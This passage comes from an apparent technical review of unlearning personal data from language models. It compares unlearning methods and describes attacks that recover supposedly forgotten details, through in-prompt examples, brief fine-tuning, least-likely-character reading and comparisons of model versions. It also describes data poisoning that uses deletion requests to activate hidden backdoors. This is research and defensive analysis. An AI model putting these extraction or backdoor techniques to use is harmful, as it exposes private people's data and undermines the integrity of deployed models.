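The methods so far treat a person's postcode and their medical record alike. Jeon, Kwon and Koo (2026), in *UnPII*, give each item a risk index R between 0 and 1 and multiply its unlearning loss by 1 + R. The index combines seven factors, including how precisely the item identifies someone, how sensitive it is and how hard it is to change. For l exposed items and k factors,

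R = tanh(0.025 · k · l + sum of the items' weighted risk scores)

where tanh is a function that keeps the result below 1. With seven factors, a single item with a risk score of 0.8 gets an index of 0.75, and one with a score of 0.2 gets 0.36. Their losses are multiplied by 1.75 and 1.36, so the riskier item receives only about 1.3 times the weight of the milder one. Combinations count for more, and five or more exposed items bring the index close to 1.

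Jeon and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on 1,700 invented pieces or combinations of personal data and had it forget 1%, 5% or 10% of them. They applied the weighting to gradient ascent, NPO and DPO. Compared with the same methods unweighted, it improved success at forgetting by up to 11.8% and performance on other content by up to 6.3%, while the combined score rose by at most 5%. Gradient ascent on 5% of the data didn't follow this trend until the researchers changed a setting. The gains are modest, and training took 27.5% longer on average. GPT-4o assigned the risk scores in the experiments, but an organisation has to decide them for itself.

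A third measure, which improved by up to 12.4%, is higher when the model also withholds personal data that was in its training set but not in the forget set. Withholding this data would count as an error under the retraining standard, because a retrained model could still reproduce it. It arguably benefits privacy, but it suggests that the model has partly learned to avoid a type of question instead of forgetting particular answers.

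### Cleaning a model before sharing it

A hospital that has fine-tuned a model on patient records may want to share it with other hospitals. *Leverage Unlearning to Sanitize LLMs* (Boutet and Magnana, 2025) proposes a method called SANI for sanitising the model first. Its erasing phase resets a random half of the neurons in the last layer. Its repair phase then continues training the model on the same records, but without training it to predict any word on a blacklist of names and other identifying terms.

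They tested it on GPT-2 and on BERT, an older kind of language model that fills in hidden words. Both had been fine-tuned for 64 passes over 928 hospital discharge summaries, in which realistic substitutes had replaced the patients' details. In BERT, one pass of repair added about 30 percentage points to the share of identifiers the model failed to predict. After 13 passes, about a fifth as many as in the original fine-tuning, the model revealed hardly any more identifiers than one never trained to predict them, and its accuracy on hidden words had returned to its earlier level of about 72%. GPT-2 followed the same pattern, but with lower accuracy.

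In a second experiment, they took the released version of BERT and blacklisted 380 names of people, places and organisations found in a collection of books from its training data. The model originally predicted these names about 470,000 times, which fell to 60,000 after one pass and 30,000 after two. Its score on a separate task, recognising emotions in tweets, stayed at 0.92 to 0.93 out of 1.

However, the improvement came from terms that appeared very often. On average, each blacklisted term occurred about 5,000 times in the texts. The model predicted the rarest terms slightly more often after unlearning, probably because it had fewer other words to choose from. Those rare terms are the closest match to a private person's name. The test also counts any use of a blacklisted word, even in the wrong place, so a good score shows that the model avoids the word, not what it still associates with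 the person.

### What the tests ask

Most of these experiments test whether the model still answers a direct prompt. Jang and colleagues and TinyMem gave the model the beginning of the original text and had it choose the most probable token at each step. Jeon and colleagues asked questions and searched the answers for the private details. TOFU is stricter because it also compares the model's probabilities with those of a retrained model, but it uses invented people whose biographies the model learned in a short round of fine-tuning.

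A test that always chooses the model's most probable token can miss a lot of memorised data. If a model gives a phone number a probability of 5%, the number may never appear in such a test. Someone who instead samples 32 responses at random, according to the model's probabilities, has about an 81% chance of seeing it at least once. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* uses 32 attempts per prompt in its measurements.

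The wording matters just as much. Staufer counted 39% of the facts about well-known people as memorised by Llama 3.1 8B when the true answer had to come first in all 11 phrasings, but more than 80% when one phrasing was enough. A developer who checks a single phrasing after unlearning could easily miss a fact that another phrasing would reveal.

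## Is unlearned personal data erased or only hidden?

Most current methods hide personal data without fully erasing it. The data is erased if nobody can learn more about it from the unlearned model than from a model retrained without it. It is only hidden if the model no longer reveals it in answer to ordinary questions but someone can still extract it another way. Researchers have recovered supposedly forgotten postcodes, birth years and email addresses by putting examples in the prompt, by briefly retraining the model and by reading its probabilities.

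### Who might try to recover it

The risk from hidden data depends on what people can do with the model. Chatbot users can only send prompts and read the answers. Customers of a fine-tuning service can also train the model on their own examples, usually without seeing its weights. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can do both and also read the probability of every possible next token.

Chat users are by far the largest group, so a method that stops them from retrieving personal data prevents most everyday harm, such as a stranger asking for someone's phone number. A company that hosts its own model can also monitor prompts and reject training files full of names and addresses. None of these precautions works once the weights are public, because the developer can't recall the copies, and anyone who saved the model before the deletion can still get the data from the old version.

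### What prompts alone can reveal

In *Machine Unlearning of Personally Identifiable Information in Large Language Models*, Parii, van Osch and Sun (2025) tested what a chat user could extract from a model. They invented 225 people and wrote ten questions and answers about each, covering 16 kinds of personal data, including bank account numbers and illnesses. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to memorise the answers and then had it unlearn 200 of them.

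Their benchmark, UnlearnPII, asks for the same fact in several ways. Besides the original question and reworded versions, it uses one fact about a person to ask for another, and it reverses questions, for example by giving a phone number and asking whose it is. The table shows how often the model revealed the right person's data, in per cent:

| Method | Original question | Reworded | Through another fact | Reversed |
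|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| PERMU | 0.2 | 0.6 | 3.6 | 12.3 |
| PERMUtok | 0.5 | 1.2 | 3.8 | 4.5 |
| Gradient ascent with retain set | 13.7 | 18.9 | 7.5 | 10.5 |
| NPO | 28.8 | 36.3 | 9.4 | 14.5 |

PERMU corrupts the person's name inside the model so that the model can no longer identify whom the question is about. It takes the probabilities the model gives with the name corrupted, subtracts a multiple of the model's normal probabilities, and trains the model to match the result. PERMUtok, which Parii and colleagues developed, replaces parts of the name in the text instead. On the original question, both did about as well as retraining, but reversed questions still revealed more than they should have. The figures for questions that go through another fact are less reliable because they come from only about 60 prompts.

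The competing methods may be better than they look here, because Parii and colleagues ran them with default settings. They also made the models memorise the data unusually well, and they note that sparser personal data might be easier to remove.

After PERMUtok, most kinds of data no longer leaked in answers to the original or reworded questions. Occupations leaked 9% of the time, diseases 6.7% and treatments 6.2%. Parii and colleagues suggest that such facts are harder to erase because they have more connections to other knowledge. But they are also easier to guess than a bank account number, and the breakdown doesn't show how often a retrained model would have guessed them.

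An attacker with only chat access can also put a few examples in the prompt, such as several names with their email addresses, before asking for the address they want. This sometimes works even when the unlearning method appears to block every direct request.

### Bringing the data back with 50 examples

In *PrivUn*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared nineteen methods on personal details from the Enron emails. They trained Llama 3.2 3B on the emails and on news articles, then tried to recover the details by asking directly, by adding examples to the prompt, and by fine-tuning the unlearned model on 50 samples. The table shows recovery rates in per cent when the developer had listed a fifth of the private data for removal. The last column is a score for answering questions about the news (higher is better).

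| Method | Direct question | Examples in prompt | After fine-tuning | News score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 14.5 | 29.9 | 60.6 | 27.4 |
| Retrained model | 0.0 | 5.0 | 13.1 | 26.7 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.5 | 0.5 | 54.3 | 26.7 |
| NPO | 0.5 | 0.2 | 56.8 | 23.8 |
| DPO | 0.0 | 30.6 | 66.0 | 10.0 |
| "I don't know" training | 16.7 | 32.6 | 67.7 | 29.0 |
| RMU | 0.0 | 0.0 | 18.3 | 8.4 |

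After DPO, direct questions recovered no personal data, but adding a few examples to the prompt, which an ordinary chat user could do, brought recovery back to the level of the original model. Gradient ascent and NPO withstood both kinds of prompt, so on this evidence they protect fairly well against someone who can only chat. Another method, which pairs each person with someone else's details, raised direct leakage from 14.5% to 30.7%.

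Fine-tuning undid most of the protection. The retrained model is the right baseline because fine-tuning on 50 samples teaches any model what the answers should look like, and an email address is often easy to guess from a name. The original model's recovery rate was 47 points above the retrained model's, and the rate for the model unlearned with gradient ascent was still 41 points above it.

RMU came closest to the retrained model, but it ruined the model's answers about the news. RMU may have hidden the data better than this result suggests, because Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the RMU model for ten epochs and the retrained model for only three.

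Chen and colleagues point out that an attacker could do this through a commercial fine-tuning service, without access to the weights. They also tried the attack on the birth dates and birthplaces of TOFU's invented authors. After gradient ascent, direct questions recovered none of these facts, but fine-tuning brought back 26% of them, compared with 2% for a retrained model.

They repeated the Enron experiments on GPT-2 Large and concluded that the pattern holds there too, but the fine-tuning test provides little evidence about that model. After fine-tuning, the recovery rate was 46.7% for the original model and 42.1% for the one retrained without the emails. Because these rates are so close, a high recovery rate after unlearning is not evidence that the emails were hidden rather than erased.

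### Where the hidden data stays

Chen and colleagues argue that most methods produce only shallow unlearning. They cite the gap between recovery by direct questions and recovery after fine-tuning, which exceeded 50 points for 15 of the 19 methods. But the model that had unlearned nothing also had a gap of 46 points, so a large gap doesn't by itself show that unlearning was shallow.

The researchers also compared the models' internal representations using centered kernel alignment, which measures how similarly two models represent the same texts at a given layer. It is 1 when the representations have the same structure. After NPO, the similarity to the original model stayed above 0.98 through most of the 28 layers and then dropped sharply at layer 24. After RMU, it had already fallen to 0.83 at layer 20, the layer the researchers had chosen as RMU's target.

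This fits the idea that NPO mainly changes how the last layers turn stored information into words. But a similarity near 1 doesn't prove that the private data is still there, since removing a few email addresses might hardly affect a layer's overall activity. The fine-tuning results are stronger evidence that the data remains, because 50 samples can't teach a model thousands of addresses it has lost.

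Chen and colleagues developed Representation Anchoring Unlearning to reach deeper layers without RMU's side effects. RMU pushes the representations of private text towards a random direction, whereas the new method pulls them back towards those of the base model, which had not yet been trained on the emails. When the method started at layer 20, recovery of the listed data after fine-tuning fell to 34%, while the news score stayed at 27.7. Recovery was 48% when it started at layer 16 and 49% when it started at layer 24.

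That is a much better compromise than RMU, but 34% is still far above the retrained model's 13%. The method also needs a copy of the model from before it saw the private data, so a hospital that fine-tuned a public model on its own records could use it, but a developer whose original web data contained the phone number could not.

### When the developer knows only some of the data

A developer rarely has a complete list of the personal data in a model. Chen and colleagues therefore had each method unlearn between 5% and 100% of the private details, and measured recovery separately for the listed and unlisted details.

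The rates for listed and unlisted details were usually almost the same. With a fifth of the data listed, gradient ascent combined with training on the retain set left 53.1% of the listed details and 53.3% of the unlisted ones recoverable by fine-tuning. Listing just 5% of the details brought leakage in answers to direct questions below 1% for both groups. Chen and colleagues call this spread to unlisted details a ripple effect.

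This result may be less reassuring than it sounds for people whose data nobody listed, because the model may have learned only to avoid a type of question, as in the UnPII experiments. Every question in the Enron test asked for the same kind of detail about one person in the same form, and the high recovery rates after fine-tuning fit that explanation. The two groups also differed on TOFU, where fine-tuning after gradient ascent recovered 26% of the listed facts and 9% of the unlisted ones.

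To find out which unlisted details were affected most, the researchers measured how much the log-probability of each private string fell during unlearning. They compared this fall with three possible kinds of connection to the listed data:

- Whether the people wrote to each other made no difference. The correlation with closeness in the network of senders and recipients was −0.047.
- Similar internal representations mattered somewhat, with a correlation of 0.36 at the last hidden layer.
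- Similar gradients mattered most, with a correlation of 0.73 for gradient ascent and 0.55 for NPO.

One well-connected person's address even became about 40 times more likely after the model had unlearned other people's data.

The strong correlation with gradients is less surprising than it looks. If ḡ is the average gradient on the listed data and gᵢ is the gradient on an unlisted string i, one small step of gradient ascent changes the loss on that string by about

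η (gᵢ · ḡ)

where η is the step size. Chen and colleagues used this same product, gᵢ · ḡ, to measure similarity, and the fall in log-probability is the rise in loss. Calculus therefore predicts a correlation for a single step. What the experiment adds is that the prediction remains useful after many steps, and that the social network is no substitute for it.

They used the result to choose which data to unlearn. Gradient ascent on the 10% of private details whose gradients best matched the average across all the private data left 32% recoverable by fine-tuning, about the same as unlearning a random half. This saves computing, but it doesn't help a developer with an incomplete list of private details, because the average includes the details missing from that list.

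### Reading the least likely digits

Someone who has the weights may be able to recover unlearned data without training anything. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Hu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) recovered supposedly forgotten data by picking the characters to which the model assigned the lowest probability.

The researchers combined 20 first names with 20 last names to create 400 invented people, and gave each a year of birth, a blood type, a Canadian postcode and a nine-digit social insurance number. They worded each question about these details in four ways, which produced 6,400 question-answer pairs. They trained DeepSeek 7B and Qwen3 8B on the pairs and checked that the trained models reproduced the answers word for word. They then applied five unlearning methods to one type of data at a time, targeting the birth years or blood types of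 20 people, or the postcodes or insurance numbers of five.

The table shows why the least likely character can be the right one, using invented numbers for one digit of the memorised phone number described earlier. The last column gives the correct digit's lead, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the correct digit's probability to that of any other digit.

| Model | Correct digit | Each other digit | Lead |
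|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised the number | 0.95 | 0.0056 | 5.1 |
| Never saw the number | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Trained in reverse | 0.0001 | 0.11 | −7.0 |

Gradient ascent doesn't stop when the right digit's lead over the others reaches zero, so that digit ends up about a thousand times less likely than any other. The model can only make one digit so unlikely if its weights still contain information about which digit it is, so the gap is a trace of the memorised data.

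Hu and colleagues tested a model that had unlearned by gradient ascent with a penalty for changing its answers on the retain set. Asked for Taylor Zimmerman's postcode in the ordinary way, the model printed a string of sixes, sevens and eights. To recover the postcode, they gave the model the question and the beginning of its answer, "Taylor Zimmerman's address postcode is", and chose the least likely character at each position. They considered only letters or only digits at each position, because Canadian postcodes alternate between the two. The chosen characters spelled N5J2E7, which was correct.

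With that method, they recovered up to 97% of the characters in five people's forgotten postcodes. They also applied the method to a model trained without the forgotten data. Its scores fluctuated around chance, which shows that the method doesn't produce correct answers by itself.

The results for the five methods are easier to compare on birth years and insurance numbers, where an exactly right answer scores 0%. For years, the score is the distance from the true year as a percentage of 20 years, capped at 100%. For insurance numbers, it is the number of single-digit edits needed to correct the answer, as a percentage of nine. "Reading" means choosing the least likely characters for the first three methods and the most likely ones for the other two.

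| Method | Year: ordinary answer (%) | Year: reading (%) | Number: ordinary answer (%) | Number: reading (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 100 | 32 | 87 | 36 |
| With training on retain set | 69 | 44 | 93 | 16 |
| With penalty for changes | 85 | 7 | 100 | 11 |
| "I don't know" training | 82 | 3 | 53 | 33 |
| NPO | 50 | 50 | 87 | 84 |

"I don't know" training failed for a different reason. It mainly changes how an answer begins. When the researchers supplied the words "Emma Harris's year of birth is" and allowed only digits that could form a plausible year, the most likely digits gave her birth year.

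NPO held up best. Random guesses between 1975 and 2005 would score about 49% on birth years, so NPO's 50% is nearly ideal, and gradient ascent's 100% is a sign of nonsense answers. Hu and colleagues instead treat NPO's lower score as a sign that it had not fully removed the birth years. The highest score is the wrong target, because tuning a method to reach it encourages the overshoot that exposes the data.

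The researchers did find possible traces of the data after NPO. They had the model list its most likely postcodes. When the list had ten or more, the closest one was nearer to the true postcode than the closest of the same number of random postcodes. But they didn't run this test on the retrained model, so some of the advantage may come from general knowledge of postcodes.

More training didn't solve the problem. As gradient ascent with retain-set training continued, the model's ordinary answers got worse, while the characters it rated least likely got closer to the truth. Some higher learning rates prevented the data from being read this way, but they also badly damaged the model's answers about everyone else. PINT, which removes the statistical link between a representation and the next token, should in principle avoid the trace, because an unusually unlikely digit is also such a link,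 but Hu and colleagues did not test it. PERMU may be vulnerable, since its subtraction can make the true answer less likely than it would be in a model that never knew it, and Parii and colleagues tested only prompts.

Rounding the weights to four bits, which developers do to make models smaller and faster, did little to bring the data back. Scores for ordinary answers barely changed, although earlier experiments had found that such rounding could partly restore unlearned general knowledge. Rounding also often made the least likely characters less informative. For gradient ascent with retain-set training, the score for insurance numbers read from those characters rose from 16% to 82%. The trace in these characters apparently depends on small differences that coarse rounding can destroy, but someone with the full weights has no reason to round them.

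A chat user can't carry out this attack if the service returns only text. Someone with the weights can do it with little compute and no training. Some methods marketed as unlearning protect even less against that person, because they only add an instruction to the prompt or adjust the output probabilities, and removing the instruction or adjustment restores the original model.

### Rare data leaks more than the average suggests

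Published results are usually averages over randomly chosen data, which can hide a greater risk to people with unusual details. In the Enron emails, the Houston area code 713 appears 135,307 times and the Allentown code 484 appears once. A random test set will almost never include a code that rare.

Wei, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Underestimated Privacy Risks for Minority Populations in Large Language Model Unlearning*, measured whether minority records leak more than others after unlearning. They define a minority as any group of records that share a rare value, demographic or not. They first made GPT-2 unlearn 100 random emails that contained phone numbers. Then they changed the area codes in those emails to 484, a rare code, trained a new model and made it unlearn the changed emails. Nothing else in the emails differed, so any extra leakage had to come from the rare code. In a third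 test, they unlearned emails that originally contained the rarest codes.

They used membership inference and compared each unlearned model with a retrained one:

leakage = (AUC of unlearned model − AUC of retrained model) / AUC of retrained model

The AUC is the probability that the attack ranks a random forgotten email above a random unseen one as a likely member of the training data. If it is 0.50 for the retrained model and 0.57 for the unlearned one, the leakage is 0.14. Perfect unlearning gives zero, and a negative value indicates an overshoot. The results for an attack based on the model's loss were:

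| Method on GPT-2 | Random emails | Same emails, rare code | Emails with real rare codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.190 | 0.283 | 0.340 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.089 | 0.140 | 0.127 |
| SCRUB | 0.167 | 0.251 | 0.321 |
| Noisy gradient descent | 0.093 | 0.144 | 0.157 |

Changing three digits raised the leakage by about half. Across three datasets, two models and three attacks, rare data leaked at least 20% more than random data in most cases. Much of this gap existed before unlearning, because the models had memorised the rare data more strongly, and the unlearning methods did not close it.

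The pattern was less regular on Llama 2 7B, where gradient ascent overshot more on random emails (−0.56) than on the altered ones (−0.43). Wei and colleagues recommend reporting the worst of the three cases. By that measure, noisy gradient descent offered the best balance between privacy and usefulness. But the version they tested also adds noise during the original training, so a developer can't fully apply it to an existing model.

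Attacks designed for individual examples reveal still more. Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning*, chose vulnerable examples and trained stand-in models to learn how each example behaves after unlearning. The attacker could query only the final model. After a method based on gradient ascent was used to remove selected seven-token sequences from a language model, the attack identified up to 54% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of sequences that had never been in the training data, whereas random guessing with the same false-positive rate would identify 1%.

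### Checking a single text or a whole subject

Stand-in models require a lot of compute for large language models. *REMIND* (Cohen, Nemcovesky and Mendelson, 2025) proposed a test for a single text that needs less compute. It makes slightly altered copies of the text by swapping some tokens for similar ones, and records the model's loss on each copy. The losses tend to vary less across copies of unlearned text than across copies of text the model still remembers or has never seen. A small classifier uses this pattern to sort texts into forgotten, retained and unseen.

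Averaged over several models and benchmarks, the classifier distinguished forgotten texts from the others with an AUC of 0.81, while the best competing test reached 0.64. The classifier's AUC was often above 0.9 on hazardous knowledge. On TOFU, the benchmark in this set that most resembles personal data, it was between 0.54 and 0.58 when 5% of the authors were forgotten, which is close to chance.

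Cohen and colleagues interpret the flat pattern as leftover memory. It could equally be a side effect of unlearning, since a model that has become insensitive to a text may retain none of its contents. The test can therefore show that someone had a text removed, a fact that may itself be sensitive, but it doesn't recover personal data such as a phone number. It also requires the model's loss on chosen texts and up to 1,000 labelled examples to train the classifier. An auditor working with the developer could get these much more easily than a chat user.

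TRIAGE, the framework by Ataee and Triantafillou, needs the weights and works on collections of text. For every weight it examines, it calculates the same squared-gradient importance as SSD, before and after unlearning. If I(S) is the list of importances for a collection S, the relative change is

‖I_after(S) − I_before(S)‖ / ‖I_before(S)‖

The program calculates this for the forgotten subject, for closely related texts that the model should keep, and for general text. A well-targeted method should change the importances much more for the forgotten subject than for the other two. In a test of unlearning hazardous knowledge from Llama 3.1 8B, RMU changed them by 7.1% for the forgotten subject, 6.0% for related texts and 0.2% for general text. Three other methods changed them by less than 1% for each kind of text.

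For hazardous knowledge, such a tiny change suggests that the method did very little. It would be weaker evidence of that for a phone number, because removing a few shallowly learned examples may require only a small change to the weights, as Ataee and Triantafillou note. They also caution that even a large change doesn't prove removal. Their measurements average over 200 texts at a time, so they can't show whether the model still holds a particular person's number.

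## Can unlearning itself cause leaks or activate backdoors?

Unlearning can leak personal data and activate backdoors, even when it is done by retraining the model from scratch. A deletion creates a second version of the model, and someone who can compare the two versions may learn about the deleted record even if the new version reveals nothing by itself. Deleting some people's data can also make other people's data easier to detect, and an attacker who contributed training data can use a deletion request to activate a hidden backdoor.

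### What two versions of a model reveal

Suppose a hospital retrains a model after a patient asks for their record to be deleted. An attacker who already has the record gives it to both versions. If the old version's prediction for the record is noticeably more confident than the new version's, the record was probably in the original training data.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2020) turned this idea into an attack in *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy*. It needs only the class probabilities from both versions of the model. The attacker trains stand-in models on similar data, deletes records and retrains, then uses the results to train a small classifier to distinguish deleted records from records that neither version used. The table compares the attack's AUC with that of ordinary membership inference on the original model, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In these results,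 the developer retrains from scratch after each deletion.

| Model and data | Original version only | Both versions |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, census data | 0.497 | 0.882 |
| Logistic regression, Insta-NY | 0.490 | 0.983 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.630 | 0.881 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 0.548 | 0.719 |
| Small network, handwritten digits | 0.496 | 0.511 |

The decision tree was only two percentage points more accurate on its training data than on new data. Models like that usually resist membership inference, and the ordinary attack did no better than chance. Comparing the models from before and after unlearning still exposed most deletions. The network for handwritten digits revealed almost nothing under either attack. Most of these models had only 5,000 training records, so each record had more influence than it would in a large model.

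An attacker who has both sets of weights may be able to reconstruct a record they have never seen. Bertran, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning*, showed this for linear regression, where the derivation is short. The model predicts an outcome y from a list of features x as x · β, where β is the list of weights. Training minimises the squared errors plus a penalty on large weights, and the best weights satisfy

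C β_before = b

Here C is the sum of x xᵀ over all training records, plus a constant on the diagonal for the penalty, and b is the sum of y x. Deleting one record (x, y) removes its share from both sides:

(C − x xᵀ) β_after = b − y x

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

C (β_before − β_after) = (y − x · β_after) x

The bracketed term on the right is a single number, the new model's error on the deleted record. Multiplying the change in the weights by C therefore gives a scalar multiple of the deleted record.

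The attacker can find the right scale from the constant feature that most regressions include, which is 1 for every record. Suppose the features are this constant, a person's age and their number of children, and the left side is (0.5, 21, 1.5). Dividing by the first entry gives (1, 42, 3), so the person was 42 and had three children. The attack fails only if the new model's error on the record is zero, because then the weights don't change.

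The derivation assumes perfect retraining, so better unlearning can't fix the problem. The attacker doesn't know C, which depends on the training data, but can estimate it from similar public records. Bertran and colleagues did this with US census data from three states, retraining the model after each deletion, and reconstructed the deleted records almost perfectly. Ordinary membership inference on the original models had been about as accurate as guessing.

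For other models, the change in the weights approximates the gradient on the deleted example once corrected for the curvature of the loss. Bertran and colleagues used this approximation to reconstruct recognisable photographs from simple image classifiers.

Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Benchmarking Privacy Vulnerabilities in Selective Forgetting with Large Language Models*, tested many of these attacks under the same conditions. On a ResNet-18 retrained without some of its CIFAR-10 images, the 2020 attack reached an AUC of 0.66, lower than in the original experiments. Reconstruction worked better. One attack used only the class probabilities from both versions of a small network and produced CIFAR-10 images with a cosine similarity of 0.97 to the deleted ones, where 1 is a perfect match up to overall scale. An attack that used only the original model reached 0.64.

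### Comparing versions of a language model

Approximate unlearning can leave a more direct trace in the weights than retraining does. After one step of gradient ascent, the difference between the new and old weights is the gradient on the deleted text, multiplied by the step size. An attacker with both sets of weights can therefore search for a text whose gradient points in the same direction.

In *Textual Unlearning Gives a False Sense of Unlearning*, Du, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran this search on models that classified online comments by the writer's age or income. They trained each model on 1,000 comments written by GPT-4 and had it unlearn one. The attacker also knew which unlearning method the developer had used. After gradient ascent on Pythia-1.4B, the reconstructions contained about 81% of the deleted comment's words. The share was about 40% on OPT-1.3B, a model of similar size,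 and the words were often in the wrong order. Du and colleagues tried this reconstruction on four approximate methods but not on retrained models.

They also tested an attacker who already has a comment and sees only one score for it from each version. If the score changed a lot, the attacker guesses that the developer deleted the comment. The table shows how many comments the attacker identified correctly with just one mistake, in a test with 64 comments. In the formulas, p is the probability the model gives to the comment's label.

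| Score | Retraining | Gradient ascent | NPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | 4.6 | 14.3 | 10.6 |
| −log p | 27.6 | 4.7 | 5.9 |
| log(p / (1 − p)) | 4.5 | 18.2 | 21.8 |

Du and colleagues conclude that retraining is more vulnerable than approximate unlearning here, but this is true on only one of the three scores. Anyone who knows one score can calculate the other two, so an attacker who knows the unlearning method could use whichever score works best. When each method is judged by its worst result, retraining is still the most exposed of the three methods, though by a smaller margin than the second row suggests.

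An attacker can also use retrained language models to reproduce deleted text. Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, give the attacker the beginning of a deleted passage and the probabilities that both versions assign to each possible next token. The attacker scores each token as

log p_after + w (log p_before − log p_after)

and chooses the highest. The bracket measures how much the deletion lowered the token's probability, and w sets how strongly that counts. At w = 2, the score ranks tokens by p_before² / p_after. Suppose the deleted record says "asthma". The old version gives "asthma" a probability of 0.30 and "anxiety" 0.40, while the new version gives them 0.05 and 0.45. The old version alone would print "anxiety". The combined values are 1.8 for "asthma" and about 0.36 for "anxiety", so the attacker picks the right word. To avoid nonsense, the attacker ignores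 tokens that the old version considered extremely unlikely.

Wu and colleagues fine-tuned each model on a dataset, then repeated the fine-tuning from the same starting point without a tenth of the data. They also simulated an attack on medical records, using invented patients whose names, birth dates or visit dates an attacker might know. The table shows the percentage of deleted passages whose remaining text the attacker reproduced exactly.

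| Data | New version only | Old version only | Both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| News, Phi-1.5 | 0.4 | 10.1 | 22.4 |
| News, Llama 2 7B | 1.3 | 38.4 | 43.8 |
| TOFU, Phi-1.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 | 12.0 |
| TOFU, Llama 2 7B | 1.0 | 9.3 | 13.3 |
| Medical records | 0 | 14 | 21 |

Anyone who kept the old model could already extract some of the text, so the additional harm from the deletion is the difference between the last two columns. That difference was smaller when the old model had memorised the data more thoroughly. The deletion worked almost perfectly against anyone who had only the new model.

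The attack is easiest with open-weight models, since people often keep earlier copies. Wu and colleagues suggest that users of a hosted model could save its probabilities before the deletion and compare them later. That would be harder than keeping the weights, because the attack needs the old version's probabilities after every new token, and the attacker would have them only for the continuations they requested before the deletion.

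### Deletions that expose other people

Removing the records that are easiest to detect can make other records easier to detect. Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022), in *The Privacy Onion Effect*, trained 200,000 image classifiers on random subsets of CIFAR-10 to measure how reliably membership inference could detect each of its 50,000 training images. They then repeated the experiment without the 5,000 images that were easiest to detect.

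At a false-positive rate of 0.01%, the attack originally detected 1.5% of all the training images, but only 0.1% of the 45,000 that were to remain. After the removal, it detected 0.6% of those 45,000, whereas the figure would have stayed at 0.1% if each image's exposure were fixed. Removing the outer layer of exposed images had exposed another layer, which gives the effect its name.

The likely reason is that similar unusual images make each other harder to detect. Suppose the training set has two photographs of aeroplanes taken from the same odd angle. A model trained without one may still recognise it because of the other, so an attacker can't easily tell whether it was in the data. Once the developer deletes one, the other becomes easier to detect. Carlini and colleagues found support for this explanation by examining ten images that had become much more exposed. For each one, removing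 25 selected training images produced more than half the increase in exposure that removing all 5,000 had caused.

They also ruled out several other explanations. Removing 5,000 random images hardly changed the attack's success, so the smaller training set was not the cause. Adding 5,000 mislabelled images from CIFAR-100 didn't restore the protection, so the network having more room to memorise other images was not the cause either.

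This matters for unlearning because the people whose data is most exposed may be the most likely to request deletion. An attacker could also request deletions that expose a particular person. In one example, removing ten carefully chosen images raised the attack's accuracy on a target image from 66% to 81%. The attacker would need to get those particular images deleted, and most targets are less sensitive. For ten randomly chosen target images, removing the 25 most influential training images raised accuracy from 67% to 71% on average.

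Later experiments confirm that deletions can affect the remaining data, though sometimes only slightly. When Chen and colleagues deleted a single record, comparing the model before and after deletion identified remaining members with an AUC below 0.6. Qian and colleagues removed a random tenth of the training images and found that many of the remaining ones became more exposed. This fits Carlini and colleagues' result for random images if others became less exposed and the average barely changed. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) tested five unlearning methods on six datasets and also found that unlearning can make retained records easier to detect.

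The person who requests a deletion may be well placed to exploit this. *Dual-View Inference Attack* (2025) points out that such users have typically had access to the model both before and after the deletion, and finds that this combined access helps them infer whose data is still in the training set.

### Deletion requests as an attack

An attacker who contributes some of the training data can arrange for a backdoor to stay inactive until the developer deletes certain examples. Zhang, Tan and colleagues demonstrated this on four datasets in *Exploiting Machine Unlearning for Backdoor Attacks in Deep Learning System* (2023). Before the deletions, the model rarely gave the attacker's answer and passed existing backdoor tests. Afterwards, it responded to the trigger, and its accuracy on ordinary inputs remained good.

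Exact unlearning doesn't help here, because the attacker's poison is still in the remaining data. The same is true when a developer has found only part of the poison, but here the attacker chooses what the developer removes, and a request that cites privacy gives the developer little reason to suspect an attack.

Zhang and colleagues proposed checking each deletion request by examining how the model responds to the examples in it, and their checks identified malicious requests effectively. Such checks are much less useful against the later attack in *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* (Arazzi, Nocera and Vinod P., 2025), because its requests contain only ordinary, unaltered examples, which give a filter nothing to detect. Arazzi and colleagues argue that no defence can fully prevent such an attack. A developer could still look for the poison before training or test the model after unlearning,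 but they report that their attack withstood existing defences too. They tested it on small image datasets, so it may work differently on large language models.

### What the safeguards cost

A developer worried about malicious deletion requests can test the model for backdoors after every deletion. Running a trigger search such as Neural Cleanse each time takes a lot of computing, but a clean result from before a deletion is weak evidence that the new model is clean.

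SISA, which trains separate models on parts of the data, offers some protection against both problems. It made the 2020 membership attack less accurate, apparently because averaging the models' answers reduces the influence of any one record. With SISA, an attacker also had to contribute much more data to activate a backdoor by deletion. But SISA made Zhang and colleagues' checks on requests less effective, and the developer has to adopt it before training.

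Batching deletions makes individual records harder to pick out. In linear regression, when several records are deleted together, the right side of the equation becomes a sum of those records, each multiplied by the new model's error on it. In Chen and colleagues' experiments with logistic regression, deleting ten of 5,000 records at once lowered the attack's AUC from 0.972 to 0.842, which is still strong. Batching also makes people wait longer for their data to be removed. It may do even less against text extraction, since Wu and colleagues found that forget set size had little effect on their results.

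A developer can also reveal less about each prediction. Against the same kind of logistic regression model, publishing only the most likely class and its probability left the attack's AUC at about 0.95. Publishing the class without a probability reduced it to about 0.55, but users then can't tell how confident the model is. The protection depends on the attack. In Qian and colleagues' benchmark, an attack that used adversarial examples and needed only class labels was right 94% of the time on CIFAR-10.

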